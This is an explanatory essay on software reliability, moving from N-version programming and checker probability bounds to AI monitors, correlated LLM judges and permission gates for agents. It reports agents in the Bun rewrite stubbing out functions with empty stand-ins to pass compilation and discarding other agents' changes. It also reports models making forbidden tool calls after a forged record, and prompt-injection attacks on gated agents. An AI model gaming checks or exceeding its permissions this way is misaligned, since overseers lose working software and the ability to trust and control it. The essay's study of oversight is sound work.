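About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The programmers attended two different universities, but all the common faults in the preliminary analysis occurred at both. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

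Algirdas Avižienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several former students disputed the result, objecting that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers and a casual process. They pointed to a stricter experiment at UCLA, where only one pair among 82 faults was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Their programs had also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates.

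A NASA experiment provides stronger evidence than either argument. Four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's, and 921,000 tests again contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. One of the critics was in the group that reached this conclusion.

Extra versions made failures much less common in Knight and Leveson's experiment. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while a group of three that voted failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, each group would have averaged only about one failure. More testing of each program may not close this gap. Shimeall and Leveson later found that extensive testing was unlikely to expose the faults that caused shared failures, perhaps because people who design tests overlook the same things as people who write programs.

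### Why hard inputs defeat separate programs

Two programs can fail together even if they were written independently, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that any program has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. When one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 10 percent chance of failing too. Both therefore fail on one input in 10,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

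Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general form of this result, which goes back to theoretical work from the 1980s. Let θ<sub>A</sub>(*x*) be the probability that a program built by method A fails on input *x*, and define θ<sub>B</sub>(*x*) in the same way for method B. Averaged over all inputs,

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

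Here *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* are the overall failure rates. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

A good checker therefore uses a method with different weaknesses from the master's. Long division would have caught the Pentium's division error because it handles the numbers that hit a bad table entry as easily as any others. Usually, though, nobody knows the covariance between the two components' failures, because measuring it requires enough tests to observe them failing together. Multiplying their failure rates was meant to avoid those tests.

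### When multiplying is legitimate

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply two small probabilities without knowing the covariance. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and is simple enough that engineers might claim it has no design faults.

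Littlewood and Rushby replace the simple system's failure rate with the probability that it contains any fault that could make it fail. They call such a system "possibly perfect". A perfect system in this sense will never have a critical failure, though it may still depart from its detailed requirements in harmless ways.

Let *p<sub>A</sub>* be the probability that the complex system A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let *p<sub>B</sub>* now be the probability that the simple system B is not perfect. The reactor is in danger only if both fail:

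$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ fails}) &\le \Pr(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is not perfect})\\
&= \Pr(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ is not perfect}) \times \Pr(B \text{ is not perfect})\\
&= p_A \times p_B
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because a perfect B never fails. It also allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. The last line holds because, once *p<sub>A</sub>* is known, a fault in B is no evidence about whether A will fail on this demand.

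If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is one chance in 100 that B is imperfect, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Multiplying the failure rates of A and B understates the chance that both fail, because a hard demand makes both failures more likely. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect is settled when it is built and doesn't depend on the demand. The derivation already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so hard demands cannot make the result worse.

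The product, one in 100,000, is an average over two possibilities, weighted by how likely engineers think each one is. If B is perfect, the two systems never fail together, but if it isn't, they may fail together as often as once in 1,000 demands. Nobody would therefore observe a failure rate of one in 100,000 at a single plant.

Those judgements can also be linked. If the same misunderstanding of the reactor affected both designs, A would fail more often and B would be more likely to contain a fault. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for causes common to both, which gives a bound of

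$$C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, which raises the total in the example to about one in 50,000. Common causes soon limit how low the total can go. If engineers improved both numbers to one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby extend the result to a master that works continuously under a checker. The rate of undetected failures is then at most the master's failure rate times the probability that the checker is imperfect, plus an allowance for anything the two share, such as a sensor.

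### False activations

The same product does not protect against a checker that acts when it shouldn't. An error gets past the checker only if the master has failed first, which is rare, but the checker can raise a false alarm at any time. Let *q* be the probability that the checker has a fault that can cause false alarms, *f* the rate at which such a faulty checker raises them, and *m* the rate of false alarms from shared parts. The rate of false alarms is then at most

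$$m + f \times q$$

If a false alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby think *q* may have to be as low as one in a million. This requirement can be looser if testing the checker shows that *f* is small, or if the fallback is harmless.

A checker can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays during the recovery.

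Trying to prevent false alarms can also disable a useful checker. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped in flight because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby, who suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms, would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks. That would have revealed the problem earlier and probably caused few false alarms.

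In both cases, the designers had chosen a poor indicator of the real danger. Littlewood and Rushby do not count the quality of the indicator as part of the checker's perfection, because an indicator can work well in some situations and badly in others. Similarly, a program that checks an AI's output may be perfect at blocking doses above a listed maximum, but the probability that it is imperfect does not measure how often a dose below the maximum harms a patient.

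### Justifying the second number

Engineers can measure *p<sub>A</sub>* by testing, at least down to about one in 10,000. They have to judge *p<sub>B</sub>* from other evidence, such as a simple design, a precise specification, a machine-checked proof and tests without failures. If one test fails, B is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace it entirely. They consider values of *p<sub>B</sub>* between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing this probability.

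Testing alone is weak evidence of perfection. A long run without failures could mean that a program is perfect or that its failures are extremely rare. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, show that in the worst case, confidence in perfection would not rise even after infinitely many successful tests. They propose a weaker claim, "quasi-perfection", which means a failure probability below some tiny number ε. If *p<sub>B</sub>* is now the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

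$$\varepsilon\,(1-p_B) + p_A\,p_B$$

For a reactor with about 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of one in 10,000 would make a quasi-perfect system 99 percent likely never to fail. But with the earlier values for *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>*, the bound would be about one in 9,000, much worse than the original one in 100,000. Staying close to the original would require an ε of around one in a million. Showing that ε is that low by testing alone would again take about three million tests without a failure, so the argument still depends on a simple design and proof.

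Developers cannot claim that a learned checker is possibly perfect. If they have measured a miss rate above zero, they know it is imperfect, so *p<sub>B</sub>* is 1 and the bound is *p<sub>A</sub>*, the same as with no checker. Quasi-perfection doesn't help either, because a classifier that misses 5 percent of bad outputs fails far more often than once in a million. Even if a learned checker had passed every test, nobody could support a claim of possible perfection by reading the checker, and there is rarely a specification to prove it against. It may still catch most of the master's errors, but developers can find out only by measuring how often the two fail together.

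### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a program, so Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 AI models running in five coding tools and asked each for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on the million inputs.

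The AI programs were better overall than the students', and 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs had failed independently. This comparison understates the problem, because one program that failed 10,469 times accounts for most of the expected cases. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 shared failures, compared with about five expected.

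Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake occurred in all three languages and in programs written by models from several companies. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

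Ron and colleagues also tested every possible group of three, with the majority deciding:

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

They regard this as strong evidence that the technique is useful. It does protect well against one unusually bad program. But without that program, the single versions average only about 173 failures, so the gain over a typical version is much smaller than it appears in the table. Voting also can't correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs make it.

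### Models that accept each other's mistakes

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The greater concern is that models with higher accuracy agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

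A model acting as judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models judge written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a large Llama model's. The Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51 percent right against the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy.

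Adding more judges may help surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, their votes are worth about as much as this number of independent votes:

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges is less than one. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items people disagreed on, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Even so, the measured difficulty of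 the items explained only about 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Correlations between pairs don't reveal how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three checkers face four equally common inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group: who fails | A, B and C | A | B | C |
| Second group: who fails | A and B | A and C | B and C | Nobody |

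In both groups, each of the three checkers fails on half the inputs, and each pair fails together on a quarter. But all three fail together on a quarter of the inputs in the first group and on none in the second.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports this kind of excess in practice. All 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of the 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 percent. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong. Still, no vote among those models could have produced the listed answer to any of the 17.

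Developers often try to reduce shared errors by choosing a checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much this helps when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

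$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The researchers tested 15 models from five families, using probes that read their internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

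The formula shows why the benefit is small. If both models accept 20 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving one model's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces them to 6.3 percent. A more accurate checker from the same company may therefore be better than a less accurate one from a different company.

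Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, and a very short program can detect this. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test exposed 30 to 78 percent of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't expose an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other.

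### An unproven layer in the middle

Since nobody can prove that a learned checker works, it may work best between the master and a simpler checker that people can verify. Nuclear plants similarly use a limitation system to correct the reactor before the shutdown system has to act.

The middle layer reduces the number of demands on the shutdown system. Suppose a plant would have ten demands a year without this layer, and the shutdown system fails on one demand in 50,000, as in the earlier example. The chance of a dangerous failure is then about one in 5,000 per year. If the limitation system deals with nine of the ten demands, the chance falls to about one in 50,000. Nobody has to prove that the limitation system works if it cannot interfere with the shutdown system and the one in 5,000 risk without it would be tolerable.

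This calculation assumes that the remaining demands are no harder than the others, which may be wrong. Suppose one demand in ten is hard, and the complex shutdown channel fails on 1 percent of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. If the middle layer handles only the easy ones, the plant has far fewer emergency shutdowns, but the complex channel fails as often per year as before. Engineers therefore have to test the complex channel again on the demands that still reach it. The simple channel's chance of being perfect doesn't change, because perfection doesn't depend on how hard the demands are.

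For an AI system, a learned middle layer could also catch errors that the final checker's specification doesn't cover. The final checker on a medical system might block only overdoses, while the learned layer also checks for bad advice. But the learned layer is then the last protection against bad advice, and the possibly-perfect argument does not apply to it.

Such a layer is especially hard to test when failures come in many kinds, each of them rare. Suppose a master can fail in 10,000 different ways, each of which occurs once in 10 million cases, so that it fails once in 1,000 cases overall. A million tests would produce about 1,000 failures of about 950 different kinds. Fixing all of these would reduce the failure rate by less than a tenth, because more than 9,000 kinds would never have appeared. If the master had only one kind of failure and the same overall failure rate, the first few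 thousand tests would almost certainly reveal it, and fixing it would remove the whole problem.

The same million tests could give a good estimate of the middle layer's average performance. If it caught 900 of the 1,000 failures, it would probably catch about 90 percent of failures in use, as long as the mix of cases stayed the same. But nobody would know how it handles any of the 9,000 kinds that never appeared in the tests. If one of those kinds became common, the middle layer might miss every instance of it.

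## Checking what an AI agent may do instead of what it says

An AI agent might delete a company's accounts for thousands of different reasons, most of them not covered by any test. A rule that allows it to delete files only in one other folder prevents this whatever the reason. This is an envelope check, like the one that brakes the trolley before it reaches the wall. The program that enforces the rule can be small enough for people to read and verify, but it protects only against harms that someone can express as a limit on the agent's actions.

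### How a permission gate works

A permission gate sits between an agent and the tools through which it acts. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes a gate of this kind. Each action goes through four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format, such as "delete" followed by a file name.
2. The gate compares the proposal with its rules.
3. If the rules allow the action, the gate issues a token, which is a single-use permission for exactly that action. Otherwise it refuses or asks a person.
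4. The tool acts only if it receives a valid token, and the system records the decision in a log.

The token is a code that the gate computes with a secret key *k*, which the agent doesn't have:

$$\text{token} = \text{MAC}_k(\text{action},\ \text{serial number},\ \text{expiry time})$$

A message authentication code (MAC) is computed with a cryptographic function that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. Suppose the agent gets a token to delete "draft.txt" and attaches it to a command to delete "accounts.xlsx". The code for the new command doesn't match the one in the token, so the tool rejects the command. Each token also has a serial number, which lets the tool reject a token that has already been used. Each log entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changes to old entries can be detected.

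Writing the same rule into the agent's instructions gives much weaker protection. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a test in which models were told not to make certain calls without permission and then received a forged record. Three OpenAI models attempted the forbidden call in at least 99 percent of cases, while one Anthropic model never did. A check outside the models rejected every unauthorised call. It also rejected all 452 attempts to reuse a token, though only within a single running program.

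A gate also needs information about everything its limit covers. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes, and one central program with the complete accounts accepts or rejects them one at a time. Sterling proves that no proposal can then break a declared limit, even if an attacker controls the agents.

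### Giving the checker broken designs

Engineers can check the gate itself by examining every possible state of a small model of it. Soni's model has 291 possible states. In all of them, no action happens without a valid token, no token works twice, and no action happens after a supervisor has ordered a stop.

A faulty checking program that always answered "safe" would have given the same result. Soni therefore built three broken versions of the gate, each missing one of these protections, and required the checking program to reject them. The program found a four-step way to act without a token, a five-step way to reuse a token, and an eight-step way to act after a stop order. The broken versions stay in the test suite, so a test will fail if a later change stops the program from detecting these faults.

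This is good practice, but the result covers only the order in which verdicts, tokens and actions occur. Soni's gate also uses a risk score, which the model leaves out. In a separate test, the gate blocked all 432 attempts to make a small language model carry out planted instructions. If those attacks were representative, the true failure rate is probably below 0.7 percent, but a determined attacker would look for unrepresentative ones. Soni acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests.

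Engineers can use broken designs to test whether a checker rejects bad work, but they also have to test whether it accepts good work, especially if an AI system wrote the rules. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to turn written company policies into rules for a gate that runs without AI. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got started. Another rule would have required the customer's approval just to look up a flight.

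A conventional program found many such faults by comparing the rules with a list of the tools and the information each tool accepts. It repaired or rejected 37 percent of the proposed rules for an airline and 13 percent for a shop. Other faults appeared only when the researchers replayed recorded conversations through the gate. In runs where the agent had done its task correctly, one draft rule would have blocked 95.9 percent of the tool calls it applied to.

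With the corrected rules, the share of the airline agent's changes to bookings and other records that broke the policy fell from 66.3 percent (234 of 353) to 2.6 percent (3 of 116). Compliant changes fell only from 119 to 113, so the gate seems to have removed mostly violations.

A gate can also help an agent do its job. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that in similar airline tasks, 78 percent of the agent's failures left the database wrong without any error message. The agent might cancel a non-refundable booking and report success. Four short hand-written rules raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, because the agent received a reason for each refusal and could try something else. Nearly all the improvement came from one rule, which was right all 161 times it refused. Another was right only 5 percent of the time. Most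 tasks still failed, since blocking a forbidden cancellation doesn't help the agent find the right flight.

### An agent that tidies a company's files

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy a shared drive. The agent may read, move and edit anything on the drive, but it may delete files only in a folder called "temp". Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes permissions of this kind, which specify the folders where an agent may read, make changes that can be undone, or make changes that cannot. The gate gives these verdicts:

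| Proposed action | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete temp/old-log.txt | Allow | Harmless |
| Delete accounts/2025.xlsx | Refuse | The rule prevents the loss |
| Delete temp/../accounts/2025.xlsx | Refuse | The rule prevents the loss if the gate works out the file's real location |
| Change "30 days" to "90 days" in a contract while fixing its layout | Allow | The company may be paid two months late |
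| Delete the only signed copy of a lease, which someone left in temp | Allow | The company loses the lease |

In the third row, the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the address begins with the permitted folder but leads to the accounts. A gate that tested only the beginning of the address would allow the deletion. An engineer could build this faulty gate on purpose to confirm that the tests catch it.

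The last two rows are harder to fix. The contract edit is an ordinary edit to a file the agent may change, and the gate has no information about the terms the company agreed to. Yu and colleagues found a case of this in simulated attacks on a banking agent. Their gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks, the agent made the attacker's payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy permits.

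When the gate does not simply allow an action, the company has three main fallbacks, each with its own cost.

Refusing an action leaves the work undone, which hardly matters for an old log file but can matter for a payment. Yu and colleagues' gate reduced the share of banking tasks completed from 79.2 to 70.8 percent even when there was no attack. For example, it blocked the payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

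Asking a person takes time and attention. If the agent proposes 5,000 changes, reviewing them all at 30 seconds each takes about 42 hours. If the gate sends only the 100 irreversible changes for review, it takes 50 minutes. Metere warns that overloaded people approve everything, so the longer review may also be less careful. If nobody answers in time, Metere's gate blocks the change.

**A reversible trial run** holds the agent's changes in temporary storage until someone accepts or discards them. The agent can finish without interruption, but the changes take up space, and a colleague may edit the same files in the meantime. A trial run also can't undo an email the agent has sent. It protects the company only if another check follows it, because someone still has to notice the altered contract among thousands of changes before accepting them.

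### Compilers and test suites

Software developers have long relied on checkers that don't assess the quality of the code. A compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. Many compilers include a type checker, which catches mistakes such as adding a date to a name. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.

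In May 2026, AI agents used these checkers to rewrite Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude translated the program in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it.

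Sumner relied mainly on the test suite. It was written in a third language, so it could test both the old and new versions, and it existed before the agents started. On Linux, it ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Before adopting the new code, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running.

The compiler was a useful guide for the agents, but code could compile without working. According to Bun's account, when Sumner asked the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. So he also had separate copies of Claude review every change, giving them only the new code and telling them to assume it was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled but would have released the same piece of memory twice, once immediately and again later through another library.

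Some mistakes got past all three. By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all of which the team had fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages:

- In Zig, a check called "assert" always runs the code inside it.
- In Rust, the compiler removes "debug_assert!" and everything inside it from the version that users receive.

The line contained a step that registered a file for automatic reloading, so it worked for developers but was missing for users. In another case, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

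The agents also needed limits on what they could do. Within minutes, some were running commands that discarded other agents' changes, and Sumner told them to stop. When tests overloaded the computer, Sumner decided that asking the agents was not enough and had the operating system limit memory and processor use. Those limits did not cover the disk, so the computer still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

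### How much the tests proved

Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asked in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* how a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the old code could be good enough to catch the bugs in a million new lines.

The 19 faults confirm that it couldn't, but the tests only had to show that the new version behaved like the old one in the cases they covered. The compiler then ruled out many memory mistakes that the tests had missed. Because the two checkers have different weaknesses, they are more useful together than two test suites written in the same way.

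Even so, the compiler's guarantee has gaps. Rust lets programmers mark sections as "unsafe", where they, rather than the compiler, must make sure some of the memory rules are followed. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 of these sections and also found faults in functions marked as safe. The change log *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026) records that the team added another checker, Miri, and fixed a serious memory fault days after adopting the new code.

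Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in an ordinary installation. Prisma, an outside company, reported that the Rust version behaved better than the previous stable release under the conditions Prisma cared about, but that the unsafe sections still needed auditing and the translated code still needed review.

Other projects should not expect the same result from weaker tests. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely considers an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the program well to be conditions for success. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) retested the published output of 11 AI systems that translate C programs into Rust and found 160 defects. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective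 translations. For 81 of these, the check had never compared the C program and its translation on an input that would have exposed the defect.

One of these systems had to translate a function that computes *n*(2*n* − 1), but its translation computes *n*². For *n* = 3, the right answer is 15, and the translation gives 9. The system recorded the translation as having passed Kani, a tool that can check a Rust program on every input within set bounds. But the test was set up so that it never reached the comparison between the original and the translation. It also allowed only the values 0 and 1 for the original, and the two formulas agree on those, so even a working comparison would have found no difference.

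The mistake was in how the translation check was set up, not in the tool. *Kani* (2026) reports that the tool found eleven bugs in widely used programs that other tests had missed, including one that 16 million rounds of random testing had failed to find. The people who set up the translation check would probably have discovered their mistake if they had tried it on a translation they knew to be wrong. Only one of the 34 systems Hassnain surveyed was reported to have been tested this way.

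Hassnain also planted bugs to test the new checks. The checks caught 91 percent of the planted bugs for one system but only 20 percent for another. A program with a single bug of the planted kind would have had about an 80 percent chance of passing the weakest check. Reporting the share of planted bugs caught beside a success rate would help readers judge how strongly a pass suggests that a program is correct.

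### Which checks deserve the most trust

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, ranks the checks that developers use when an agent works without supervision, and counts which kind dominates in 50 published procedures:

| Rank | Check | Share of procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed test with an exact answer | 50% |
| 2 | A rule about the output, such as a required format | 20% |
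| 3 | Slower evidence from tests or real use | 6% |
| 4 | An AI model acting as judge | 22% |
| 5 | Approval by a person | 2% |

Macedo puts fixed tests first because they give the same answer every time and need no supervision. An AI judge's verdict is only an opinion, and human approval doesn't count as automated checking. If a developer needs an AI judge, Macedo recommends a different model from the one that did the work.

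Others would put people much higher. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that agents now often fail because they misunderstand what the user wants, and that tests cover only a narrow part of correctness. If the same AI writes the program and its tests, the tests aren't independent evidence. An agent that thinks a shop's discount applies before tax, when the owner meant after, will write a test that confirms the wrong price, but the owner would notice the mistake on the first receipt.

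The disagreement is partly about what the ranking measures. It orders checks by how repeatable and automatic they are, so a check's rank is a poor guide to how much of the task it covers. A fixed test ranks first even if it never reaches its comparison and therefore checks nothing. Bun's AI reviewers rank fourth, but they found bugs that the compiler had accepted. When two checks test the same property, the higher-ranked one is usually the better choice, but a developer has good reason to use both if they test different properties.

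### When the harm is in the meaning

The main objection to permission gates is that much of the harm an AI system can do comes from what its words mean and how people act on them. An agent that may email customers performs the same action whether the email is helpful or defames a competitor. Sterling acknowledges that the system will enforce a limit even if people specified it badly. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the attacker only wanted the agent to say something to the user, so the gate had no action to check. A learned classifier could read the text, but it would make mistakes that nobody could rule out by inspecting the classifier.

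Defenders of gates can reply that people should narrow the task until a rule does express the harm. This works well for the tidying agent. Tidying is mostly a matter of moving files, so the company can forbid edits and deletions entirely. A short program can then compute a fingerprint of every file's contents before and after, and confirm that the two lists match:

$$\{\text{fingerprints before}\} = \{\text{fingerprints after}\}$$

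The lists include repeats, so the program would also detect the loss of one of two identical copies. The agent can no longer change the payment terms or delete the lease. It could still move a salary list into a folder that everyone can open, but a second rule can forbid moves that give anyone new access to a file. The remaining risk is mostly misfiling, which the company can undo using the log. However, these limits also prevent the agent from merging duplicates or correcting outdated documents.

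Narrowing works best when an organisation already has exact rules. Sterling applied the method to medical billing and the disclosure of security flaws. Reddy and colleagues limit their claims to rules that a program can check using the proposed action and the current records.

Checking actions works less well when people use the system for its judgement. Suppose a pharmacy uses an agent to answer questions about medicines. A gate can stop the agent from changing prescriptions, but a wrong answer could still hurt someone. The pharmacy could let the agent choose only from answers that pharmacists have approved, and a very short program could enforce this. The agent would then be much less useful for unusual questions, and it could still answer a patient's question with an approved answer to a different one.
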